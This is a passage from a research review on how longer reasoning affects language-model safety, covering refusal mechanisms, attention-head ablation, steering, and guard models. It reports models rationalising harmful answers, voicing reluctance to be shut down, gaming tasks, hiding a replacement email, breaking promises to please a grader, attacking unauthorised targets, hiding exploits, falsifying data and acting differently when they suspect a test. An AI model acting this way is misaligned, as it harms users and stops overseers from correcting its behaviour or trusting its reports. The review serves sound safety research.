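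As training went on, the model followed the principles less, and a larger model judged its reasoning to be increasingly motivated. This happened with the harmless preferences too. In one trace, the model argued that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to fight racism. The training rewarded the behaviour and the excuses appeared alongside it, so the excuses look more like a consequence of the new behaviour than its original cause.

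However, the main version of the experiment somewhat encouraged this pattern, because for the harmless preferences, the prompt asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles. With a stricter prompt, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly. Each test set had only about 60 questions.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A trace can accurately record biased reasoning and still mislead a reader. They found that a small monitoring model sometimes flagged a violation when given only the answer but approved it when also given the reasoning.

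A conflict between learned rules and later rewards may explain why some models write more excuses than others. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, the models trained on written principles ended up about as harmful as the original gpt-oss-20b but argued their rules away far more often. The principles slowed the learning of harmful behaviour. Halfway through the later training, the models with principles answered 60% of the disguised harmful requests, while the original model answered 82%. But a version trained without the rule against harm learned about as slowly. Explaining the reasons for the rules in training also made little difference to the harmful answers or the excuses.

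## Interventions on attention and internal refusal signals

Researchers can learn which sentences matter by rewriting a trace, but not how the network turns them into an answer, so they have also changed the hidden states directly. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablating a whole refusal direction is less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models. Several groups have therefore tried more targeted interventions, such as switching off individual attention heads.

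Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The distilled Llama model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. The outputs of the heads in each layer are added together, so a researcher can multiply one head's output by zero and leave the rest running. If the model then refuses more often, that head was probably lowering the chance of refusal.

### The refusal cliff

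Yin and colleagues used this method to study the refusal cliff, the sudden drop in predicted refusal at the end of a trace. Their probe takes a hidden state $h$ and estimates the probability of refusal as

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b),$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. They trained it on 256 examples, using the last layer's hidden state at the last token before the answer. Half of the examples were harmful requests that the model refused, and half were harmless requests that it answered. The probe was right more than 95% of the time on further examples of the same kind.

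They then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. In poorly aligned models, its score for harmful requests rose to a plateau about as high as in well-aligned models of the same family. The score then fell steeply at the closing tokens, the fixed text that ends every trace. The Phi and Qwen3 reasoning models, which refused more reliably, showed little or no drop.

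Cutting the thinking short made the drop smaller and refusals more common. This fits the experiments that capped the traces of distilled DeepSeek models. But it doesn't show that length causes the drop, because cutting a trace also removes anything the model would have written later, including excuses.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers gave the probe each head's output at the closing tokens, with the other heads in that layer set to zero. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed the score strongly towards compliance. This calculation leaves out how later layers transform a head's output, so ablation is the more important test.

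Without any intervention, the two smaller distilled models complied with 31% to 32% of plain harmful requests and 19% to 38% of disguised ones. Ablating the 3% of attention heads that most suppressed refusal, about 31 heads in the distilled Llama model, brought harmful compliance below 10%. Ablating 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers didn't have the models write answers at that level because removing so many heads can make the text incoherent.

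This is interventional evidence that the heads contribute to harmful answers. But Yin and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal and don't describe ablating the same number of random heads for comparison, so the ablated models may have become more likely to refuse any request. The researchers also warn that removing a head can damage unrelated abilities, and that other parts of the network may compensate for the loss.

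They also used the cliff to choose training examples. Training on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, reduced compliance with plain harmful requests from 32.0% to 5.0% in the 8B model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the 7B model. These rates are close to the 2.5% and 1.0% they got with the full set. The result is weak evidence that the cliff itself matters, because Yong and Bach got large reductions from 50 safety examples without selecting them this way.

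### What a probe measures in the middle of a trace

Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as an intention to refuse, which the model abandons at the end. That interpretation holds only if a probe trained at one position also works at all the others.

The probe may have learned to detect harm instead of refusal, because all the refused requests in its training examples were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. Further training that taught models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed that judgement.

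A model that has largely stopped refusing could therefore produce a high plateau just by recognising harm. The probe might start to measure refusal only at the closing tokens, where Yin and colleagues trained it. In that case, the model may never have been on course to refuse, and the cliff would mark a change in what the probe measures.

The probe may also depend on the words the model is about to write. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a last-layer probe on Qwen3-1.7B to tell refusals from wrong answers and identified the tokens the probe favoured. The top ten were all forms of "as", because the model's refusals nearly always opened with a phrase about its knowledge cutoff. Yin and colleagues' probe may similarly detect that the next word will be "Sorry". Such a probe would work well just before the answer but not in the middle of a trace,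 where the next word is never the start of the answer.

There is also evidence that a single token can be a poor predictor of a model's eventual answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b to multiple-choice questions. Simple probes on one token performed near chance throughout the traces, but probes that combined information from all tokens up to that point succeeded. Refusal may be easier to predict because it has only two outcomes, but a refusal score from an arbitrary token mid-trace still needs to be checked against what the model does when forced to answer at that point.

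Ri and colleagues avoided moving a probe between positions by making a new measurement at each one. They compared the average hidden states of refused and answered requests, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$, with the spread within the two groups:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\text{spread within the groups at } t}.$$

This is the measure that was high at the start and end of the trace and low in the middle. That pattern can occur in the same model as the cliff, where the refusal score is high in the middle and low at the end. In an invented example, the probe gives every harmful request 0.8 in mid-trace. At the end, it gives 0.9 to the requests the model refuses and 0.2 to those it answers. The answered requests then show a plateau and a cliff, but the two groups are easiest to tell apart at the end because their mid-trace scores are the same.

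The low values in the middle may also come from a growing spread within each group. The first token of a trace is often the same word, but later tokens can concern almost anything. If the distance between the averages stays at 4 while the spread grows from 8 to 32, $J$ falls from 2 to 0.5.

Yang, Yu and colleagues found that the refusal signal collapsed at the start of the trace instead. Averaged over all layers, the gap in this signal between their distilled DeepSeek models and related chat models widened abruptly at the first token the models wrote. Relative to the signal's average strength, the gap widened by 20% in the 7B model, 100% in the 14B model and 189% in the 8B model. Yin and colleagues studied the same three distilled models but found the drop at the last few tokens of the trace. The two teams measured different signals, so neither curve directly records what the model intends.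 Interventions at both ends reduce harmful compliance, which suggests that refusal can be lost or restored at more than one point.

### Reasoning-induced misalignment

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, an ICLR 2026 paper, use the term reasoning-induced misalignment for a rise in harmful compliance when a model's reasoning gets stronger. This can happen because the user turns thinking on or because developers train the model on mathematics. Their results for four Qwen3 models were:

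| Model | Harmful compliance, thinking off | Harmful compliance, thinking on | Maths accuracy, thinking off | Maths accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39% | 22.94% | 8.33% | 35.09% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76% | 15.72% | 15.00% | 43.14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63% | 23.12% | 11.67% | 42.86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41% | 14.10% | 41.67% | 42.11% |

Thinking made all four models less safe, unlike in some other studies of Qwen3. In the last model, harmful compliance nearly doubled while maths accuracy barely changed, so the effect doesn't seem to require better mathematical reasoning.

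To look for a mechanism, the researchers examined Qwen3-4B, whose prompt contains an empty pair of thinking markers when thinking is off. The hidden states between these markers distinguished refused requests from answered ones, but with thinking on, the average hidden states over the reasoning trace did not. The researchers then found attention heads that attended strongly to the space between the empty markers when the request was harmful. When thinking was on, one of these heads instead attended mostly to the word "assistant" in the prompt template. Ablating these heads with thinking off lowered the refusal score between the markers more than ablating random heads did.

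Yan and colleagues conclude that the heads support refusal by attending less to the reasoning trace. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the heads help produce a refusal signal when there is no trace, because they ablated the heads with thinking off. They also report the effect as a change in probe scores, not in the number of harmful answers. A direct test would keep the trace, block only these heads' attention to it, and count refusals.

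#### Neurons that matter for both safety and mathematics

Each layer also contains neurons, units that process the hidden state at each token separately. To find neurons linked to refusal, Yan and colleagues reworded harmful requests so that the model would clearly refuse them, then selected the neurons whose activity rose most compared with the original wording. Setting these neurons to zero raised harmful compliance by an average of 13.26 percentage points, while doing the same to random neurons lowered it by 2.19 points. Zeroing the refusal-linked neurons also reduced maths accuracy by 18.19 points, compared with 7.32 for the random neurons.

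Refusal and mathematics seem to share some neurons, so training on mathematics could interfere with refusal. But neurons that respond strongly to a change in wording may matter more for many tasks than random neurons do. A fairer control would use equally active neurons with no link to refusal.

The researchers also measured how neuron activity changed during maths training. They combined the decrease on safety prompts, $\delta_s$, with the increase on maths prompts, $\delta_m$:

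$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_s\,\delta_m}{\delta_s+\delta_m}.$$

This score is high only when both changes are large. Across eight checkpoints from the training of Qwen3-4B, the score's correlation with the rise in harmful compliance was 0.89. In Phi-3.5-Mini it was only 0.30. These correlations are weak evidence of causation, because checkpoints from one training run aren't independent and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

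A comparison of training data gives better evidence. Yan and colleagues trained eight models on maths problems with two versions of the reasoning, similar in length. One version contained shortcuts, such as seeking confirmation for a first idea or following only part of the instructions, and the other had them edited out. Harmful compliance rose by about 15 points on average after training with the shortcuts and about 2 points after training without them. Training without the shortcuts lowered it in five of the eight models.

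That difference could come from the habits models learn from the training examples, but not from the examples' length. Although the examples were about mathematics, looking for confirmation of a first idea resembles looking for an interpretation of a request that permits compliance. In another control, models were trained only to copy information from the problem. Their harmful compliance fell by 0.05 points, compared with a rise of 5.27 points after training on the reasoning, so exposure to the text of maths problems doesn't explain the rise either.

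### One edit near the start of a trace

In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best point to intervene is where a model's hidden states most clearly reveal that it is heading for a harmful answer. Using distilled DeepSeek models, they learned a safety direction from 170 pairs of safe and unsafe responses, each pair to the same request. They added this direction to the hidden state once, at the third token of the reasoning trace, then let the model continue normally.

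In the 8B model, the share of responses in which both the trace and the answer were safe rose from 29.06% to 82.05% on one set of harmful requests and from 47.48% to 74.96% on another. The refusal rate on harmless instructions hardly changed, from 5.33% to 5.40%, because a separate classifier decided when to apply the edit. Without the classifier, the rate doubled to 10.67%. The harmless instructions were everyday requests, so these results don't show how the method handles harmless requests that sound dangerous.

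The researchers also applied the edit at different points in the trace, without the classifier, and trained probes to predict whether the response would be safe. The table gives results for the 8B model on the first set of requests. AUROC again measures how well the probe ranks responses, and the gains are percentage-point increases in the share of safe responses.

| Position in the trace | Probe AUROC | Gain, direction learned at that position | Gain, direction learned at the third token |
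|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trace | 0.648 | – | – |
| First token | – | 6.4 | – |
| Second token | – | 40.9 | 55.2 |
| Third token | 0.714 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Fourth token | – | 0.0 | 45.4 |
| Fifth token | 0.750 | −1.8 | 27.5 |
| Seventh to ninth tokens | – | – | 8.3 to 12.2 |

The probe did better at the fifth token than at the third, but the edit worked less well at the fifth. So the position where risk is easiest to detect isn't necessarily where an edit has the most effect. The drop in the edit's effect is much clearer than the probe's improvement. The evidence for that improvement is thin because the AUROC on the second set of requests was practically the same at both tokens (0.676 and 0.675).

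The table also shows why one failed edit is weak evidence about a position. The direction learned at the fourth token had no effect, but the direction learned at the third token worked well when applied at the fourth. Retraining at the fourth token with different random seeds produced gains ranging from zero to 28.6 points. A researcher who tried only the original fourth-token direction might wrongly conclude that the decision was already fixed.

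#### How the edit takes effect

A further experiment showed that the edit worked almost entirely by changing the next word. The 8B model usually begins its trace with "Okay, so I'm". The edit changed the word after "so" from "I" to "the" in 94% of cases. Changing that word without editing the hidden state raised the share of safe responses by 49.6 points, compared with 50.7 for the full edit. Editing the hidden state but forcing the model to write its original next word had no benefit (−0.2 points).

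This makes an internal edit look much more like a change to the text. It also fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that small differences in the opening can determine whether a distilled model refuses. An ablation that stays on while the model writes its trace could work the same way, so a change in the final answer doesn't show that the altered head acts on the decision directly. Holding the trace fixed would separate a direct effect from one that works through the trace. Yang, Meier and colleagues did this with steering, and changed 39% of refusals into compliance.

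The best position for the edit also depends on context. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues put a neutral phrase at the start of the trace, the best position moved to the fourth token after that phrase. The effects were small in Qwen3-8B, which already responded safely about 77% to 82% of the time. Editing the first token raised the share of safe responses by 5.9 points, and editing the fifth lowered it by 4.8 points. A single early word may have a large effect mainly in distilled models with little safety training.

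### Testing attention dilution

An intervention on attention could test dilution directly, but much of the evidence comes from adversarial prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reported that a refusal signal weakened in longer traces and that some attention heads played a causal role. Adversarial prompts change more than the length of the trace, so these findings may not apply to ordinary use. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that attention to the input fell as traces grew, yet three reasoning models still refused more than 99% of plain harmful requests. This suggests that a fall in attention isn't enough to make a model comply, at least with blatant requests.

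The clearest experiment tests guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) hid an unsafe passage in neutral text and tested 15 guard configurations. As the text grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of unsafe passages detected fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. When copies of the unsafe passage replaced the neutral text, detection fell only from 85.4% to 67.5% over the same range of lengths. Length alone therefore lowered detection somewhat, but the neutral text lowered it much more. Repeating the passage also gives the model more chances to detect it, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the effect of dilution.

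In six of the models, attention to the unsafe passage fell three- to fivefold as the text grew 128-fold. The attention scores apparently offset much of the dilution from the added length. To test for a causal effect, Chen and colleagues removed the filler, which raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping an equal amount of random filler instead of the unsafe passage lowered detection to 24.0%, so shorter input alone didn't explain the improvement.

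They also kept the text fixed and multiplied attention to the unsafe passage in selected heads by two, four and eight, which raised detection by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points. The same change in random heads slightly lowered detection. This is good interventional evidence for dilution in guard models, although even the largest gain was less than a third of the gain from removing the filler.

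A similar test for ordinary thinking would start with plain requests and the model's own traces. The experimenter would lengthen each trace with either neutral filler or text of the same length that restates the request. If dilution is the cause, the filler should make refusal less likely, and the restatements should do so less or not at all. A difference wouldn't prove that dilution was the cause, because restating a harmful request may also prompt the model to think about the harm. The experimenter would then keep the text fixed and amplify attention to the original request, using random attention heads as a control.

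Masking could test the same idea without adding any text. *CASE* (2026), a paper on making written reasoning more faithful, describes how to stop selected tokens from attending to others by setting the attention scores between them to minus infinity, which softmax converts to weights of zero. If an experimenter blocked the answer from attending directly to the request, information about the request could still reach it through the trace. If the model refused as often as before, refusing didn't depend on the answer attending directly to the request, and losing some of that attention to a longer trace could hardly explain harmful answers.

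The experimenter could also block attention from the answer tokens to parts of the trace that have no bearing on harm. The remaining tokens, including the request, would then receive more attention, so refusals should return if dilution had suppressed them. Masking the whole trace would be a poorer test because it would also block any excuses or safety reasoning. All of these tests should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since more attention to alarming words could also increase over-refusal.

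## Self-preservation and rule-gaming under longer thinking

A model can misbehave even when the user asks for nothing harmful, for example by objecting to being switched off or by cheating on a task to get a better score. Longer thinking may affect these tendencies differently from a model's willingness to help with misuse. Higher reasoning effort made gpt-oss much safer on harmful requests hidden in long documents, but in other models, more thinking has been associated with more reluctance to be switched off or with more cheating. The evidence for these increases comes mainly from two studies, and in both the effect varies a lot between models and tasks.

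### Questions about being switched off

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, July 2025) looks for tasks on which models do worse as they reason for longer. Most of the paper is about accuracy, but it also covers 15 sets of safety questions, one of which tests self-preservation. In a typical question, the user tells the model that a better AI assistant now exists and that the developers have decided to unplug the old one. The model then chooses whether or not it is okay with that. The score is the share of answers that express no wish to survive.

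The researchers varied reasoning length in Claude and the open-weight models by prompting them with a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink" and a maximum number of reasoning tokens. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. They also ran Claude with thinking switched off and gave the open-weight models an empty reasoning trace. Models wrote more when the prompt asked for more, but the relationship was modest, so the researchers plotted scores against the number of tokens the models actually wrote.

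As reasoning increased, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and also rose for o3-mini. It stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. All of these models date from the first half of 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

The fall in Claude Sonnet 4 may also be an overestimate. Gema and colleagues analysed this set of questions because its trends were clear, while trends in most of the other sets were flat or noisy. The clearest of many results is usually clear partly by chance. On questions about accepting changes to their training, several models did worse once they started to reason, but further reasoning made little difference. The decline therefore seems to come from turning reasoning on rather than from reasoning for longer.

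Requesting a length still gives better evidence than sorting answers by the length a model chooses. In one of the accuracy tasks, the model had to count two items, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematics. With five irrelevant passages, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest spontaneous traces to 30% on its longest. Its accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers varied the requested budget. But as with effort settings, the wording of the request, such as "ultrathink", could itself affect the answer.

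The content of Claude Sonnet 4's answers changed too. Without reasoning, it tended to dismiss the question by denying any sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing to operate but discussed it in practical terms, such as whether a failing system is worth keeping. With 16,384 tokens, it became more introspective and wrote of "a deep reluctance" to lose the ability to interact and help. It also often questioned whether this preference was real or simulated.

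These questionnaire answers may not predict what the model would do. In the blackmail experiments described earlier, removing a model's statements about its own survival hardly changed its actions.

### Meeting the letter of a task

Specification gaming means following the literal terms of a task while violating its intent. For example, a teacher might raise test scores by drilling pupils on the exact questions. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured models' behavior, which is more direct evidence than a questionnaire. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly on the task's own measure of success but the developers or users would not have intended it.

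Eight settings give the model a chance to game its task. In a sales task, the model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, and the valid ones fall short of its quota. Gaming means reaching the quota by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In a data-entry task, the file that should describe one assignment is empty, and gaming means inventing an answer without mentioning the problem. Two coding tasks include a test whose expected output is wrong, so any program that passes every test is incorrect. In two multiple-choice tasks, the model reads in the prompt that a wrong or misaligned answer will score well.

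In another setting, which comes close to self-preservation, the model sorts a user's emails into ones to read and ones to ignore, and one email suggests replacing the email assistant with a better one. To test whether the model hides that email because of what it proposes, the researchers compare it with an email about replacing an assistant for Slack, the workplace messaging service. If a model hid the first email in 30% of runs and the second in 10% (invented figures), its gaming rate would be 20%.

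The researchers tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at low and high reasoning effort. Low and high meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the developers' own effort levels for the others. Averaged over the eight settings, all six models gamed the task more often at high effort, and the effect was largest in OpenAI's models. The error bars for low and high effort overlapped in three of the six models.

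A difference can be real even when the error bars overlap. Suppose a model games 30% of 1,000 runs at low effort and 35% of 1,000 runs at high effort. The two 95% intervals overlap, but if effort made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than 2% of the time. The rise in all six models is also some evidence that effort matters. If it didn't, and the six results were independent, all six would rise only about once in 64 tries. The results aren't fully independent, though, because every model faced the same tasks and prompts.

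Results varied considerably around the average. Every model had at least one setting where higher effort reduced gaming. When they reasoned more, the Claude models logged invalid sales less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged them more often.

Both Claude models gamed the tasks most, or tied for most, with thinking off. Some thinking therefore seems to have restrained them, and longer thinking seems to have removed part of that restraint. The distilled DeepSeek models showed roughly the opposite pattern on harmful requests, because they were safest with thinking off and least safe with their usual reasoning traces. In both cases, comparing thinking on with thinking off could mislead readers about the effect of longer thinking.

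### Longer thinking and longer training

"More reasoning" can also mean more reinforcement learning during a model's development. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this separately, using four pairs of open-weight models in which the second model was the first one with added training to reason. In every pair, the second model gamed its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. At those rates, a model that had gamed 10% of tasks would game between 13% and 27% after the training. Averaged over the models, the increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others.

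This effect is much more consistent than the effect of effort, but in three of the four pairs training and thinking changed together, because only the later model wrote a thinking trace. In the fourth pair, two versions of Olmo 3, both models reasoned before answering, and the increase was the smallest. The researchers offer another explanation for that small increase, that the earlier Olmo had already learned from traces by two trained reasoning models. Some of the earlier models also struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, which may have kept them from gaming those tasks.

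Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They compared versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run, which trained capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what the grader rewards acts the same as one that does what the developers intend.

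The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and other documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards completion | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
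|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The results are easier to interpret because the documents set the grader against another authority. If they had described only the grader, a model might have assumed that its developers wanted the same thing. The two copies of each version also had the same earlier training, so the difference between them is good interventional evidence that beliefs about the grader affect the model's behaviour.

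The researchers ran similar tests on neutral coding-style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotes. Over 14 of these tests, the model chose the grader's preferred style increasingly often as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. So the training seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to instructions in general. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

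None of this shows what happens when a given model thinks for longer, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of training and did not vary reasoning effort. More training often changes the length of a model's traces, even at the same effort setting, so differences between stages can partly reflect trace length. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could run an early and a late version of one model, each with short and long thinking budgets. If the late version cheated more even when its traces were as short as the early version's, training would have an effect apart from trace length. If longer traces raised cheating only in the late version, longer thinking would be amplifying a tendency that came from training.

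### Why misuse and the model's own tendencies might differ

The contrast may arise because models learn rules about misuse that they can recall, but often learn no such clear rules about tempting shortcuts. This fits the finding that extra thinking helps most where a clear rule applies. If so, stating a rule against the shortcut should reduce gaming. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit in each setting, gaming became rarer in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales task, but much less in the coding tasks.

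A test of a far more capable model gave a similar result. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes simulated cybersecurity exercises in which an internet connection appeared to have been left on by accident. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. This is interventional evidence that a clear rule affects the model's own tendencies as well as misuse.

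But thinking about a rule was not enough to ensure that a model followed it. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to produce attacks, GPT-6 Astra reasoned about the limits of its task in every trace and still often exceeded them. DeepSeek-R1 identified the danger in most of the harmful requests it fulfilled.

Training can also teach a model the missing rule. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted a second target outside the assigned one. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions while training GPT-6 Astra, though not in exercises like these. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the penalties made the difference. But a model can reason at maximum effort without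 this kind of cheating, at least in a test.

A full test of this explanation would independently vary whether the rule is present and how much the model thinks. If thinking increases gaming because there is no rule to recall, adding the rule should make the effect of more thinking disappear or reverse.

#### Finding the exploit

Another explanation is that extra thinking makes models better at everything, including finding ways to cheat. Some exploits take ingenuity. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, but it didn't compare short and long thinking.

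If ability is what matters, higher effort should have little effect when the exploit is obvious. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that required little skill so that they could compare weak and strong models. The small average effect of effort in their study therefore roughly fits this explanation, and the effect could be larger where exploits are hard to find.

A model that thinks for longer may also be able to solve the task properly, which makes cheating unnecessary. But in the sales and coding settings, no honest approach could earn the full score. Most ordinary tasks have an honest solution, so higher effort might increase gaming less there than in these settings, or even reduce it.

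The self-preservation results need a different explanation. A model doesn't have to discover anything to say that it would rather not be unplugged.

#### Preferences that short answers hide

Short answers may repeat a trained denial, while longer thinking may bring out an underlying preference. Claude Sonnet 4's answers are consistent with this. Gema and colleagues suggest that without reasoning, the model may give simplified responses that deny any wish to survive, whereas extended reasoning produces more nuanced self-reflection.

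But a longer trace can also create a view that the model didn't hold before. In the same paper, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Without reasoning, the model relied mostly on study hours. As it reasoned for longer, it relied less on them and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate.

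The shutdown questions may work the same way. Asking a model how it feels prompts introspection, and a budget of 16,384 tokens leaves room for a lot of it. An experimenter could ask equally personal questions about something trivial, such as changing the assistant's name, and give the model the same budgets. If longer thinking produced as much reluctance about the name, the shutdown result would reflect a general habit of elaborating on feelings and have little to do with self-preservation.

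Thinking also doesn't seem to make models behave worse in general. Reasoning makes models recommend honesty more often, for instance, and the Claude models gamed their tasks most when they didn't reason at all.

### Noticing the test

Longer thinking also gives a model more opportunity to work out that it is being tested. This is a serious confound, because the model may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Longer thinking will look safer than it is if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and more dangerous than it is if the model treats the situation as a game with no real consequences.

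OpenAI published the clearest figures by effort level in September 2026, from Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra. At the second-highest effort setting, "xhigh", 41.1% of samples included reasoning about the possibility that the model was being tested. At the highest setting, "max", 50.6% did. Part of this increase may simply be due to longer reasoning. If the rate of such mentions per token stayed constant, reasoning traces a third longer would be enough to produce the whole increase.

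Apollo also found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not regard low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because GPT-6 Astra often recognised the tests and the time for testing was short. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of test awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

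OpenAI replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra also had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer. The test awareness that the models expressed therefore can't explain the improvement, though they may sometimes have recognised a test without mentioning it.

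Stronger evidence comes from directly changing a model's awareness of being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from writing about being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take misaligned actions in situations designed to tempt it, so suspecting a test can sometimes make a model behave better.

The opposite effect is harder to establish. In the simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are fake, those attacks are much weaker evidence of danger. But a model can also mistake a real system for a fake one. The AI Security Institute notes that models from other developers have done so before going beyond their tasks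 in real incidents.

In the specification-gaming study, the models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test. They may have suspected it more often than this shows, especially since most of the developers provided only summaries of the reasoning or none at all. Test awareness could therefore still play a part in the effect of effort on gaming. The shutdown questions are, if anything, easier to recognise as a test, since few real users tell an assistant they have decided to unplug it and then give it two answers to choose from.

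A capable model told in the prompt that a situation is real may take that as a sign of a test, which is partly why Højmark and colleagues put their claims about the grader into training documents instead. They found that a model could favour users over the grader because it expected that choice to be rewarded. They suggest that the method could also help researchers study other tendencies that test awareness obscures. An experimenter could train one copy of a model to believe that a certain kind of task is always a test and another to believe that it is always real, then vary the thinking budget of both. If longer thinking changes behaviour only by helping the model notice tests, the budget should make little difference in either copy.

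## Why longer reasoning makes models recommend honesty more often

Longer thinking can make models recommend honesty more often, although it goes with more cheating in some models. Yuan and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reported the effect on honesty in March 2026. In their stable-default explanation, they argue that honesty is a stable default for the models and that thinking unsettles dishonest answers.

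### Dilemmas with a price on honesty

The researchers wrote DoubleBind, a set of everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced. The person can give the teammate credit or accept the praise, and telling the truth means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000, depending on the version. The researchers also added negative consequences to an existing set, DailyDilemmas, in which one dilemma is whether a competitive gamer should report a bug that guarantees victory.

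The model chooses between an honest and a deceptive option, labelled A and B. In the forced condition, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each letter immediately after the dilemma. In the reasoning condition, they told the model to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length, and then asked for its decision. They tested Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Olmo 3 (7 billion). The main results come from chat versions that were not specially trained to write thinking traces. They also tested Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning model, at low, medium and high levels of thinking.

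When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant a greater loss. They favoured it more often after reasoning, and generally more often still after longer reasoning. In some experiments, by contrast, people became less honest when they had more time to think. Gemini 3 Flash also favoured honesty more often when it reasoned, but its thinking level made almost no difference.

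### How much the text explains

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the content of the reasoning can't fully explain why longer reasoning makes models recommend honesty more often. If reasoning worked by building a case for honesty, a reader should be able to predict the recommendation from the trace. To test this, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash traces by the largest Gemma model, cut just before the decision. Half of the traces led to a recommendation to be honest and half to a recommendation to deceive. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the recommendations to be honest but only 53% of those to deceive, even after almost 1,000 words of deliberation. Many traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

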